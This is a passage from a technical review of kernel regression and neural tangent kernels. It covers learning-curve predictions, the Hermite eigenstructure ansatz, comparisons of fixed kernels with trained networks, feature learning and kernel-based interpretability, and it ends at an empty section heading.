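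The same thing happens with kernels from large networks. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) computed the tangent kernel of a ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-100 images. The estimated eigenvalues kept shifting as they added images, and this trend was not visible in estimates from a single sample size.

### Estimates that avoid the eigenvalues

Generalised cross-validation avoids the problem because it needs only the kernel matrix and the labels. Wei and colleagues tested it on kernels built from the gradients of ResNets with 18 to 101 layers. The networks had either random weights or weights already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The regression tasks came from five other image datasets.

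More than 90% of the predictions were within 0.09 of the measured error, in both absolute and relative terms. They were slightly less accurate at small ridges and tended to improve with more data. Across the five main configurations, the correlation between predicted and measured error was between 0.979 and 0.999. Wei and colleagues also tested an estimate based on the norm of the fitted function divided by √n, which appears in many classical bounds. Its correlation with the measured error was negative in every case, from −0.48 to −0.79. For an estimate that used the eigenvalues but not the target's coefficients, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.98, even though they had fitted its two free parameters to the measured errors.

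The kernel matrix also gives better estimates of the power laws. If λ_i falls like i^−α, the ridgeless κ falls like n^−α, so α can be estimated by computing κ ≈ 1/Tr(K⁻¹) at several sample sizes and fitting a line to log κ against log n. Wei and colleagues estimated β, the exponent of v_i², from yᵀ(K + δI_n)⁻¹y, which should grow like κ^(−(α+1−β)/α). In the synthetic example above, Simon and colleagues estimated α from the trace and β from the rate at which the ridgeless test error falls, and got 1.13 and 1.30, close to the true values.

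The theory predicts that, without noise, test error falls like n^−(β−1), and Wei and colleagues compared this with the rates they measured at the best ridge:

| Images and network | α | β | Predicted rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, random | 1.66 | 1.20 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.35 | 1.20 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, random | 1.54 | 1.07 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
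| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, pretrained | 1.27 | 1.18 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, random | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34, pretrained | 1.26 | 1.13 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

The estimates are all slightly too high, but they rank the kernels correctly. With the random ResNet-34, doubling the number of CIFAR-100 images lowers the error by only about 1%. Pretraining makes the eigenvalues decay more slowly, which on its own would raise the error because the kernel spreads its learnability over more directions. The CIFAR errors still fall faster because more of the target lies along the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues.

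In every row β is smaller than α, which explains why the norm-based estimate fails. With no ridge, the squared norm of the fitted function is yᵀK⁻¹y, which grows like n^(α+1−β). Because β is smaller than α, the squared norm grows faster than n, so the norm divided by √n rises with more data while the test error falls.

These kernels come from real networks, but the networks' weights stay fixed, and only a linear model on their gradients is fitted to the labels. The tests show that the theory predicts kernel regression well, but they don't show whether a trained network behaves like its kernel. Training the pretrained networks further in the ordinary way gave a lower classification error than kernel regression in all four cases that Wei and colleagues compared.

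### When fitting every label is best

Many networks do best when they fit their training data almost exactly, and Simon and colleagues used the power laws to work out when this is true of a kernel. Let r = δ/(nκ). It runs from 0 with no ridge towards 1 with a very large one, and r² is the ratio of train error to test error. The first equation for κ says that the learnabilities sum to n(1 − r). Putting this into the power-law calculation gives, for large n,

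test error / E_0 = [(1 − r)^−(β−1) + ασ²_rel] / [1 + (α − 1)r]

Here E_0 is the test error with no noise and no ridge, and σ²_rel = σ²/E_0 is the noise variance measured against it.

A ridge has two effects. It makes the model miss more of the target, which raises the numerator, and it reduces overfitting, which raises the denominator. For small r the numerator grows at the rate β − 1, and the denominator, multiplied by the value of the ratio at r = 0, at the rate (α − 1)(1 + ασ²_rel). The ridge therefore does more harm than good if

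σ²_rel ≤ (β − α)/(α(α − 1))

This is the power-law condition for interpolation to be optimal at large n. With no noise, it is just β ≥ α, and if β is smaller than α, the best ratio of train to test error is

(α − β)²/((α − 1)²β²)

which can still be tiny. For α = 1.3 and β = 1.25 it is 0.018.

They tested this on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10, using the tangent kernel of the ten-layer Myrtle convolutional network. Each kernel matrix took about four days to compute on a graphics processor. On all three datasets, κ and the ridgeless test error fell along straight lines on logarithmic axes, and the two exponents were similar. The straight line for the test error also suggests that the labels have very little noise, because noise of variance σ² would make the error level off at ασ².

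Without added noise, the test error on every dataset was lowest when the train error was close to zero. Simon and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the labels, in fixed proportions to E_0. The test error was now lowest at a nonzero train error, and the whole curve of test error against the ratio of the two errors matched the prediction from α and β. They had set the height of each predicted curve by hand to match the measurement at zero train error, and had obtained β from measured test errors. The experiment therefore mainly tested the shape of the curves, meaning how the error responds to a ridge and to noise.

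Simon and colleagues call overfitting obligatory in this regime because not overfitting raises the test error by a constant factor, however much data there is. This factor is small when α is close to 1. With α = β = 1.3 and no noise, a ridge that brings the train error up to a quarter of the test error raises the test error by only 7%.

Whether interpolation is optimal on CIFAR-10 also depends on the kernel. In the table above, β is below α for both ResNet-18 kernels, on the same images as in the Myrtle experiments. If the labels are noise-free, the formula puts the best train error at about two thirds of the test error for the random network and about 8% of it for the pretrained one.

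### Predicting the eigenfunctions from the covariance

All of these methods need a kernel matrix. Karkada and colleagues do without one, using the rule that the eigenfunctions are approximately products of Hermite polynomials in the principal components. They call this the Hermite eigenstructure ansatz. Let γ_i be the variance of the ith principal component, and z_i that component divided by √γ_i. Each eigenfunction has a list of degrees m = (m_1, …, m_d), one for each component, with total |m|. Then

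λ_m = c_|m| Π_i γ_i^(m_i)

φ_m(x) = Π_i H_(m_i)(z_i)

where H_0 = 1, H_1(z) = z, H_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2 and so on. The constants c_ℓ come from the kernel alone. On a sphere whose radius is the typical length of an input, any kernel that doesn't change under rotation depends only on x·x', and c_ℓ/ℓ! is the coefficient of (x·x')^ℓ in its power series. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2s²), c_ℓ is proportional to s^−2ℓ. With s² = 10, a cubic polynomial of a component with variance 1 has the same eigenvalue as the linear function of a component with variance 0.01, and the kernel learns both at the same sample size.

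The reasoning is easiest to follow in one dimension. Take Gaussian inputs with variance γ and the Gaussian kernel. Expanding the exponential of xx'/s² shows that the kernel is the inner product of the features

e^(−x²/2s²) · x^ℓ/(s^ℓ √ℓ!), for ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …

When s² is much larger than γ, the exponential in front is nearly 1, and each feature is much smaller than the one before.

1. The largest feature is the constant, so the first eigenfunction is nearly 1, with an eigenvalue near 1.
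2. Next comes x. It is already uncorrelated with the constant, and scaling it to mean square 1 gives x/√γ, with eigenvalue γ/s².
3. The third feature, x²/(√2 s²), overlaps with the constant. Subtracting the overlap and rescaling gives (x²/γ − 1)/√2, which is H_2. The feature's coefficient along this function is γ/s², so the eigenvalue is (γ/s²)².

Continuing like this produces the Hermite polynomials one after another, with eigenvalues (γ/s²)^ℓ. The errors are of relative size γ/s².

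This case has an exact solution, so we can see how wide the kernel has to be for the rule to be accurate. At s² = 10γ, each eigenvalue is 0.084 times the one before, and the rule gives 0.1. At s² = 4γ/3, the true ratio is 1/3 and the rule gives 3/4. Karkada and colleagues proved the rule in two limiting cases, a Gaussian kernel whose width grows and a kernel that is a power series in x·x' with each c_ℓ much smaller than the one before.

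### Learning curves without a kernel matrix

Predicting a learning curve also requires the target's coefficients. If images were Gaussian, each coefficient would be the average of the labels times the corresponding polynomial. Real images aren't exactly Gaussian, so the polynomials overlap slightly and these averages count some of the target twice. Karkada and colleagues corrected this using 80,000 labelled images. They took about 30,000 polynomials in order of increasing degree and subtracted from each its overlap with the earlier ones (the Gram–Schmidt process). They treated the part of the target that the polynomials missed as noise, and added the sum of the remaining eigenvalues to the ridge.

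They put these estimates into the infinite-width error formula to predict learning curves for Gaussian, Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels on images from CIFAR-5m (millions of synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10), SVHN and a low-resolution ImageNet. Some targets were single polynomials, and others were real classification tasks, such as telling vehicles from animals or even digits from odd ones. The predictions matched the measured curves well. On ImageNet, they also predicted how many examples a Laplace kernel needs to halve its error on a given polynomial, including the constant factor.

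On the same task, the direct method's predictions, made by diagonalising a matrix of 25,000 images, got worse as the training set approached 25,000, but the Hermite predictions did not. A model that gave every direction the same variance did badly, so the covariance carries much of the information.

The Gram–Schmidt step takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, as diagonalisation does, but the coefficients don't depend on the kernel, so one calculation serves for every kernel. The method still needs many labels. Karkada and colleagues point out that finding all of a target's coefficients from N examples is as hard as learning the target, but that the estimates only have to be good enough to predict the performance of models trained on up to N examples.

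They also identified three conditions that the rule needs, and broke each one on purpose:

- **The kernel must be wide.** On synthetic data whose largest variance was about 0.83, the predicted eigenvalues and eigenfunctions failed once the Gaussian kernel's width s fell to about 1.
- **The data must have many effective dimensions, unless the kernel is smooth.** The rule uses only the kernel's values on a sphere, so the inputs must have similar lengths. The effective dimension here is (Σγ_i)²/Σγ_i², and the Laplace kernel needs about 20. The Gaussian kernel works at much lower values.
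- **The data must be close enough to Gaussian.** The match worsened from CIFAR-10 to SVHN, then MNIST, then a table of mushroom characteristics. More complex images have principal components closer to Gaussian, so the theory does better on them.

The second condition limits the results on images because unprocessed CIFAR-5m has an effective dimension of about 9. For the Laplace and ReLU tangent kernels, Karkada and colleagues partly evened out the variances of the components and scaled every image to the same length. Without the scaling, the Laplace predictions were poor. The ReLU tangent kernel was especially sensitive to low effective dimension.

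Assuming that images are Gaussian is stronger than assuming Gaussian universality, which concerns only the values of the eigenfunctions. It is surprising that the stronger assumption works at all on photographs. Networks that learn features also learn these polynomials in the order of their predicted eigenvalues.

### Where Gaussian universality fails

*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) gives a concrete example for the objection that real eigenfunctions are far from Gaussian. It studies two classes separated by a region with few examples. In one dimension, the target is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. The density of the data near zero is proportional to |x|^χ, so the data thin out at the boundary only when χ > 0. The regression uses the Laplace kernel exp(−|x − x'|/s), with no ridge and no noise.

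With a wide kernel, the fitted function is nearly made up of straight lines between neighbouring training points, so it is wrong only between the last negative example and the first positive one. The gap between these two examples shrinks like n^(−1/(1+χ)), and a new input falls in it with probability about 1/n. The true test error is therefore proportional to 1/n for every χ.

Tomasini and colleagues then solved for the eigenfunctions. The eigenvalues fall like i^−2 and the squared coefficients like i^(−(3χ+4)/(χ+2)), so the formula predicts an error that falls like n^(−(2χ+2)/(χ+2)). This gives the correct rate of 1/n at χ = 0 but an incorrect rate of n^(−4/3) at χ = 1, where the predicted error with 10,000 examples is too small by a factor of about 20, ignoring constants.

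The formula fails because it assumes that the error hardly varies from one training set to another. Here the error depends on the positions of just two examples, and more data doesn't average out their randomness. This also shows in the eigenfunctions, which all become large at the same rare inputs near the boundary, so their values are neither independent nor Gaussian.

The formula is accurate when the ridge δ is large enough. The ridge makes the fitted function change sign gradually, over a distance of about (δ/n)^(1/(2+χ)), and if this distance is longer than the gap, many examples determine the function there. The two lengths are equal when δ is of order n^(−1/(1+χ)). In simulations, the predicted and measured errors agreed above this ridge and differed below it. Generalised cross-validation became inaccurate at the same ridge, so it cannot be used to detect the problem.

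Tomasini and colleagues extended the argument to d dimensions with scaling estimates that they checked by simulation. The error then falls like n^(−(1+χ)/(d+χ)), and the formula's prediction approaches this quickly as d grows:

| Dimension d | χ | True exponent | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.182 | 0.183 |
| 35 | 1.5 | 0.0685 | 0.0686 |

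The last row uses the values that fitted CIFAR-10 with its ten classes grouped into two. The difference there is too small to see in a learning curve, which helps explain why the formula does so well on images even without a ridge. But the underlying failure remains. Below the critical ridge, two models trained on different sets of CIFAR-10 images disagreed substantially on inputs near the boundary, and a hundred times more data only halved the disagreement. MNIST behaved similarly.

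## Comparing fixed kernels with trained networks

The formulas predict the error of kernel regression, but engineers train every layer of finite-width networks, with large learning rates. To find out how much these differences matter, researchers train a network and run regression with the network's own kernel, held fixed, on the same data. Kernel regression is often more accurate on small datasets. With more data the network usually overtakes it, because the network's kernel changes during training in ways that suit the task.

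### Infinitely wide networks on CIFAR-10

The first comparisons disagreed, as *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) recounts. In 2019 Lee and colleagues found that a wide residual network stayed close to its linearisation on CIFAR-10. But they stopped training when training accuracy was somewhat below 80%, and a gap in test accuracy was already opening. Chizat and colleagues widened two standard convolutional networks six- and sevenfold and found a large gap in test accuracy between training in the lazy and ordinary regimes.

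Those tests used linearised finite networks, whose kernels vary from one random draw to the next. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) avoided this by computing the infinite-width tangent kernel of convolutional networks exactly. The best kernel came from an 11-layer network with global average pooling, which averages the last convolutional layer over all positions in the image. It reached 77% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, about 10 points higher than any earlier fixed kernel derived from a random network. The finite network with the same architecture did 5 to 6 points better, even without batch normalisation and other common training aids. Random gradient features from a network of practical size were a poor substitute for the exact kernel. Linearising such a network lowered accuracy by 5 points even on the easy task of telling airplanes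 from cars.

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, ran the most systematic comparison. They used three architectures:

- a fully connected network with three layers of 2,048 neurons
- an eight-layer convolutional network that flattens its last layer into one long list
- the same convolutional network with global average pooling

In the base case, they trained each network with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no weight decay (a penalty on the size of the weights). According to the theory, a wide network should match its kernel under these conditions. They then added common training practices one at a time.

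In the base case, the kernels were more accurate than the fully connected and flattened networks but less accurate than the pooled one. The fully connected networks matched the kernels only when Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several networks with different random starting weights, so most of their deficit came from the randomness of those weights. The same averaging increased the pooled networks' lead over the best kernel.

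Weight decay and early stopping together raised the accuracy of the flattened network by 10 to 15 points, which put it ahead of its kernel. The infinite-width limit explains the size of this gain. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner of an image carries over to the others. Without pooling, this weight sharing has no effect on the output in the infinite-width limit. Finite networks can use it, but Lee and colleagues found a benefit only in those far from the kernel regime.

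They also found that the random feature kernel usually did better than the tangent kernel of the same architecture, although the tangent kernel corresponds to training every layer. With augmented data, the random feature kernel's best accuracy was 84.8% for the pooled architecture and 73.2% for the flattened one, compared with 83.7% and 70.5% for the tangent kernel. The tangent kernel's slower eigenvalue decay is therefore no advantage on this task. The comparison depends on tuning the ridge separately for each kernel and on high numerical precision. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors exceed the smallest eigenvalues of the pooled kernel at around 10,000 examples.

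### Kernels on millions of examples

Kernel regression is at a disadvantage with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as mirror images and shifted crops. A network can process a new set of copies in every pass over the data, but in kernel regression each copy adds a row and a column to the kernel matrix. To keep the matrices smaller, Lee and colleagues split the augmented data into batches, ran kernel regression on each batch and averaged the predictions.

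Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, solved the full problem instead. They spread the kernel computation over many processors and used conjugate gradients, a method that solves a linear system by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix, without inverting it. Their largest matrix covered five million images and took up about 100 terabytes. For CIFAR-10, they used augmentation to expand the 50,000 training images twentyfold. The table gives test accuracies with augmentation.

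| Architecture | Kernel, averaged over batches | Kernel, 20-fold data | Network, small learning rate | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 73.2% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 84.8% | – | 84.4% | 86.7% |
| Myrtle (ten layers, pooled) | – | 91.2% | – | 96.0% |

The larger calculation raised the flattened kernel's accuracy by eight points, which cut its deficit against the network with a small learning rate from 10.7 points to 2.6. Much of the apparent weakness of fixed features was therefore due to a shortage of computing power. A gap remains in the last row, where the kernel makes 8.8 errors per hundred images, compared with 4 for the network. The kernel's 91.2% accuracy was the highest anyone had published for a pure kernel method.

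A Myrtle kernel fitted to 1.6 million images from CIFAR-5m, which were new images rather than altered copies, reached 89.5% accuracy on that dataset. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5m had reached 89.4%, though its architecture differs from the kernel's. The kernels' squared error fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, so power-law improvement with data does not require feature learning. The exponent was larger for the more elaborate architectures.

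### Where kernels do better

Kernels have their clearest advantage on small datasets. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora (2019) reported that a classifier using the tangent kernel was more accurate on the UCI datasets, a standard collection of small tables of data, than both random forests, the previous best method, and the finite networks from which the kernel was derived. On CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 640 training images, a convolutional tangent kernel was 1 to 3 percentage points more accurate than a ResNet-34. *Random Features for the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) repeated the comparison on 90 UCI datasets with 10 to 5,000 points each. The tangent kernel again came first and a random feature approximation to it came second, ahead of boosted trees, random forests and nearest neighbours.

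Arora suggested that the kernel does well because its output varies less, since it doesn't depend on random starting weights. This matters most when there are few examples to constrain the prediction.

Kernels can also outperform trained networks on fairly large scientific datasets. Adlam and colleagues used a kernel to predict the fitness of mutated virus proteins, with between 82,000 and 284,000 measurements split into training and test sets in six ways. The kernel's rank correlation with the measurements was higher than the best published result in three cases (0.64 against 0.48 in one of them) and slightly lower in the other three. On a task with 350,000 molecules, a kernel derived from a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, against 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best known method.

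### How fast error falls with more data

The ranking of a network and a kernel at one dataset size can reverse at another, so Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly error falls as the dataset size n grows. They trained a Myrtle network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, using the 1/√k scaling so that it would match its kernel at infinite width. They gave the network and both of its kernels the same optimiser settings, then fitted a power law n^−β to the classification error of each.

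| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent kernel of the finite network at initialisation | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width tangent kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network's exponent stayed higher than the kernel's when Vyas and colleagues varied the training. Tripling the learning rate raised the network's exponent to 0.333, and cutting it to a tenth lowered the exponent to 0.262. Training on the whole dataset at each step, removing momentum and training to convergence each left it between 0.29 and 0.31. These results come from two-class image tasks, and Vyas and colleagues don't claim that they would hold for every dataset and architecture.

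The network's advantage over the kernel must disappear as the network widens, because the two agree at infinite width. With 4,000 training images, the Myrtle network's error first fell with width and then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on SVHN house numbers with 1,000 images, where it was feasible to train networks with up to 4,096 channels. For models with fixed features, more neurons always help if the ridge is tuned, but in trained networks under the 1/√k scaling, extra neurons also suppress feature learning. At a width of 1,024, the dog-and-horse exponent was still 0.279, so networks of ordinary size are a long way from the limit. The equivalence needs a width well above the number of training examples, but in practice the width is usually far below that number.

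Finite width can also hurt generalisation. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained ReLU networks on polynomials of a single direction in the input, with inputs on a sphere. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 random initialisations. They controlled the amount of feature learning by changing the scale of the output. As in the lazy-training argument, a larger scale makes the network lazier.

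Lazy networks always had a larger error than the infinite-width kernel. Networks with strong feature learning had a smaller error than the kernel over an intermediate range of n, but eventually a larger one as n grew. Averaging 20 networks removed much of the excess error, so the main cause was variation between random starts. On this task the infinite-width error falls like n^−2, while the variance of a finite network's kernel is of order 1/k, where k is the number of neurons per layer. The variance therefore takes over when n is roughly √k, which is only about 30 examples for k = 1,000, ignoring constants. Feature learning delays this crossover because it reduces the variance.

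More recent comparisons show that a network's advantage over its kernel depends heavily on the target function. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, compared networks with their tangent kernels on two synthetic tasks, staircase and multi-index functions, and on CIFAR-10. Staircase functions are sums of products of coordinates in which each product builds on earlier ones, such as x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3. Multi-index functions depend on the input only through a few directions. On both synthetic tasks, the network and kernel did about equally well up to roughly 1,000 examples, after which the network's error was smaller by orders of magnitude. On CIFAR-10, the error of a wide residual network fell at about the same rate as its kernel's up to about 10,000 images.

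### How the kernel changes during training

In 2020 Stanislav Fort and colleagues tracked the tangent kernel of networks during training. Their results suggested that the kernel changes rapidly in the first few epochs (passes over the training data) and much more slowly afterwards. If so, most feature learning would happen early, and a fixed kernel would describe the rest of training.

Vyas and colleagues dispute the second half of this picture. They trained on 64,000 images, extracted the kernel at many points during training, and fitted each extracted kernel to the whole training set. For about the first 140 steps, or half an epoch, the kernel hardly improved and the network behaved like its linearisation. After that, the extracted kernel's test error fell as a power of time until the network had fitted more than 95% of the training images, at 32 epochs. They attribute the apparent conflict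 with earlier measurements to plotting, because a quantity that falls as a power of time always seems to change quickly and then level off on ordinary axes. The kernel stops changing once the training loss reaches zero.

Distance moved says nothing about direction. A common measure of direction is the kernel's alignment with the target, yᵀKy/(‖y‖² Tr K), computed on test data. With plenty of data it tends to

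Σ_i λ_i v_i² / (Σ_i λ_i · Σ_i v_i²)

which is the average share of the kernel's total eigenvalue that lies along the target. For random ReLU features on the circle, the alignment is 0.25 for a target of frequency 1 and 0.0018 for a target of frequency 4. It reaches 1 only if the kernel consists of a single eigenfunction and the target is proportional to it.

Atanasov and colleagues found that alignment rose with the strength of feature learning and with the number of examples. They describe a mechanism from earlier work for networks that start with small weights. Early in training, while the output is still small, the kernel matrix gains a component proportional to yyᵀ, where y is the vector of training labels. The weights then grow and the kernel changes mainly in overall size. This component has y as an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue, so the network can learn the target quickly even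 if the target had a small eigenvalue under the initial kernel.

### The kernel taken after training

If the final kernel contains what the network has learned, regression with that kernel should reproduce the network. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on n images, computed the gradients at its final weights, and fitted a new linear model with those gradients as features. The new model's error closely followed the network's as n grew, even when they fitted it to n fresh images. This match wasn't guaranteed, because the new model starts from zero and doesn't include the trained network's own output. Atanasov and colleagues found the same match in their polynomial task at every width and output scale they tried.

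The trained network behaves like kernel regression with a kernel learned during training. The error formulas cover the regression but not how the kernel is learned. Vyas and colleagues fixed the regression at 500 images and increased the number used to train the network from 500 to about a million, and the kernel kept improving. They also froze the kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images and fitted them to datasets of varying size. The kernel from 64,000 images had the lower error, but error fell with dataset size with exponents of only 0.103 and 0.097 for the two frozen kernels, against 0.307 for the network. A frozen kernel has already adapted to the task, so more data adds little, whereas training the network on more data also improves its kernel.

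For this reason, some recent theory starts from the trained kernel. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) bounds the gap between train and test error by a quantity of order √(D/n), where D is an effective dimension computed from the gradients and the curvature of the loss at the final weights. For a linear model, D reduces to Σ_j (μ_j/(μ_j + τ))², where τ is the ridge and the μ_j are the eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance. This has the same form as the sum of squared learnabilities that determines overfitting in the kernel formula.

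The theorem treats the inputs as fixed and requires label noise, such as Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the trained weights sit at a strict local minimum and that the predictions respond smoothly to changes in the labels. In experiments on synthetic and benchmark data, Kharel and colleagues found that training compressed the gradient features into fewer effective directions, and that the bound agreed with the observed gaps. The bound can be evaluated only after training, so it doesn't predict which tasks will lead to compression.

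Applied work is also moving away from the infinite-width kernel. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) notes that attempts to apply this kernel to deep networks either lost accuracy or needed unnatural starting weights. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) studies networks that each store a single image. It treats the infinite-width kernel as an inaccurate model of training and recommends a finite kernel that depends on the data and the training time.

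### Features in the last hidden layer

The tangent kernel has one feature for every weight, so it takes a lot of computation for large networks. Nam, Mingard and colleagues (2024), in *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, used a smaller kernel, the inner product of the last hidden layer's outputs for two inputs. They computed its eigenfunctions throughout training and counted how many of them the network's output used. If the hidden layers were frozen at any moment, these eigenfunctions and their eigenvalues would determine how the output layer learned from then on.

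In a toy example, a network with four layers of up to 1,000 neurons learned a step function on the interval from −1 to 1. Approximating the step to within a squared error of 10⁻⁵ took about 20 eigenfunctions at initialisation. It took far fewer after training, because the leading eigenfunctions had come to resemble the step.

Feature learning also lets a network fit its data with a narrow last layer. On MNIST, a five-layer convolutional network with frozen random filters needed at least 1,000 neurons in its last layer to fit every training image. When all layers were trained, 20 neurons were enough. On CIFAR-10, the frozen network needed about as many neurons as there were training images, so a network with a last layer of ordinary size can't reach zero training error unless its features change during training.

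For most combinations of architecture and dataset, the number of eigenfunctions in use fell within a few epochs to the number of classes (ten on CIFAR-10), which Nam and colleagues call the minimal feature regime. Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 used many more, placing them in the extended regime. Adding training data could move a network from the extended regime to the minimal one, after which its test error fell faster with n. The settings that generalised best were usually in the minimal regime, but some networks in that regime performed poorly. Networks trained on random data could also reach the minimal regime, so the collapse to a few features seems to come from the training dynamics, whether or not there is anything to learn.

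### Learning in the order of the eigenvalues

Even when the features change, the initial kernel can predict what a network learns first. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer ReLU networks in the feature-learning regime, on Gaussian inputs and on CIFAR-5m images. Each target was a single product of Hermite polynomials in the principal components. They measured training time as the number of steps until the test error fell to 0.1, multiplied by the learning rate, and compared it with the eigenvalue λ that their rule assigns to the polynomial.

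The feature-learning networks learned the polynomials in the order that the rule predicts for kernel regression, but the time to learn a polynomial with eigenvalue λ was proportional to λ^(−1/2), compared with 1/λ for a network in the lazy regime. If one polynomial has an eigenvalue 100 times smaller than another, a lazy network takes 100 times as long to learn it, and a feature-learning network takes about ten times as long.

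A toy model shows how a square root can arise. Let the network's coefficient along an eigenfunction be c = √λ·a·w, with a the output weight and w the hidden weight, and let the target's coefficient be v. Gradient descent on (c − v)²/2 gives

da/dt = √λ·w(v − c) and dw/dt = √λ·a(v − c)

If w is frozen at 1, then dc/dt = λ(v − c), which is the lazy law, with learning time proportional to 1/λ. If both weights train from the same small starting value, they grow together at the rate √λ·v, so the learning time is proportional to λ^(−1/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. Each layer's growth speeds up the other's, which helps eigenfunctions with small λ most.

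The experiment measured speed with a constant supply of new examples, so it doesn't directly show how many examples a network needs. Each target was also a single polynomial. On a staircase function, learning one term can make the next one easier, and a fixed list of eigenvalues can't capture this.

### Does feature learning explain generalisation?

Networks that learn features often generalise better than their kernels, but more feature learning doesn't necessarily mean better generalisation. Göring and colleagues distinguish the strength of feature learning from its quality. Strength is how far the network's internal representation moves from its starting point. Quality is how much the network's test error improves on that of its tangent kernel. They argue that current theories measure strength, and that strength doesn't determine quality.

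Their test was to train the same network on true labels and on shuffled labels. Nothing learned from shuffled labels can help on new inputs, so a measure that tracks useful features should differ between the two runs. They tried three kinds of measure:

- **Movement of the tangent kernel.** For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as far with shuffled labels as with true ones. On staircase functions it moved further with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. When they multiplied the network's output by 100, that difference vanished, although the test error hardly changed.
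- **The number of last-layer eigenfunctions in use.** This was similar for true and shuffled labels on both tasks, in line with the collapse that Nam and colleagues had seen on random data.
- **The share of a hidden dimension devoted to each input feature.** In the first layer, this showed a clean pattern for staircase functions with 20,000 examples and true labels. The pattern dissolved in deeper layers. In the last layer, the histograms gave no hint of which network had a test loss of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and which had 6.4.

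In these experiments, the measures mostly did not distinguish networks that generalise from networks that don't. But shuffling the labels changes the task, so comparing true labels with shuffled ones doesn't show whether a network that learns features does better than the same network kept lazy on one task with real structure. That depends on the task. Atanasov and colleagues note that earlier studies found lazy training worse in some settings and better in others. They expected feature learning to help on their polynomials, because these depend on a single direction of the input, and it did.

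The result also depends on which kernel is chosen for comparison. A network can easily beat a poor kernel, while a network whose initial kernel already suits the task has little to gain by changing it. Göring and colleagues find that the alignment between a network's tangent kernel and the target is a good predictor of how the kernel performs relative to the network. Alignment depends on the target, so it is closer to a measure of quality than any of the three above.

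### Fine-tuning and interpretability

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model a little further on a new task. The weights start from values that are useful for many tasks and may not need to move far, so a linear model in the gradients could be accurate even though it would fail for training from scratch. In 2022 Sadhika Malladi and colleagues tested this on language models and found that kernel regression with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights tracked the performance of ordinary fine-tuning on a selection of tasks.

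This is evidence that some fine-tuning is nearly linear, but it doesn't show that the kernel approximates the whole model, and the two could perform similarly while making different predictions. But Wei and colleagues found that ordinary further training of pretrained image networks did better than kernel regression, which is a reason for caution. The pretrained kernel also comes from feature learning, so near-linear fine-tuning is not evidence that pretraining is lazy.

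The trained kernel may also help to identify what a network has learned. If regression with the final kernel reproduces the network, the kernel's leading eigenvectors are candidates for the network's features. Interpretability researchers have checked this in small models whose features are known. In one, a network is trained to compress 50 input features into fewer hidden dimensions and reconstruct them. The eigenvalues dropped sharply at the number of features the network could reconstruct and again at the total number of features. After a rescaling to account for the inputs' differing importance, the leading eigenvectors lined up with the true features.

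In the other, a network with 512 hidden neurons learned to add numbers modulo 29. Such networks often fit their training examples long before they suddenly generalise, which is called grokking. This network represents its answer with sines and cosines of the inputs. The theory of the task gives two groups of 56 such functions, and the spectrum had two corresponding groups of 56 large eigenvalues. The group for functions of each input separately was present before training, while the group for functions of the sum and the difference appeared at about epoch 90, when the network grokked.

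The researchers had to rotate the eigenvectors within each group to match them with individual sines and cosines, using symmetries of the task that they already knew. Large language models have no such known symmetries to guide the rotation. The researchers proposed trying the method next on small transformers, which share the architecture of language models.

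## Proofs that fixed features can need far more data

Whether a trained network does better than its kernel depends on the task, and theorists have proved that the gap must be very large for some tasks. Most of these proofs rely on the fact that a kernel's eigenfunctions do not depend on the labels, and that their learnabilities (the share of each function that kernel regression captures) sum to at most n, the number of training examples. If the target could be any one of N equally plausible functions, and N is much larger than n, kernel regression captures almost none of a typical one.

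### Counting the possible targets

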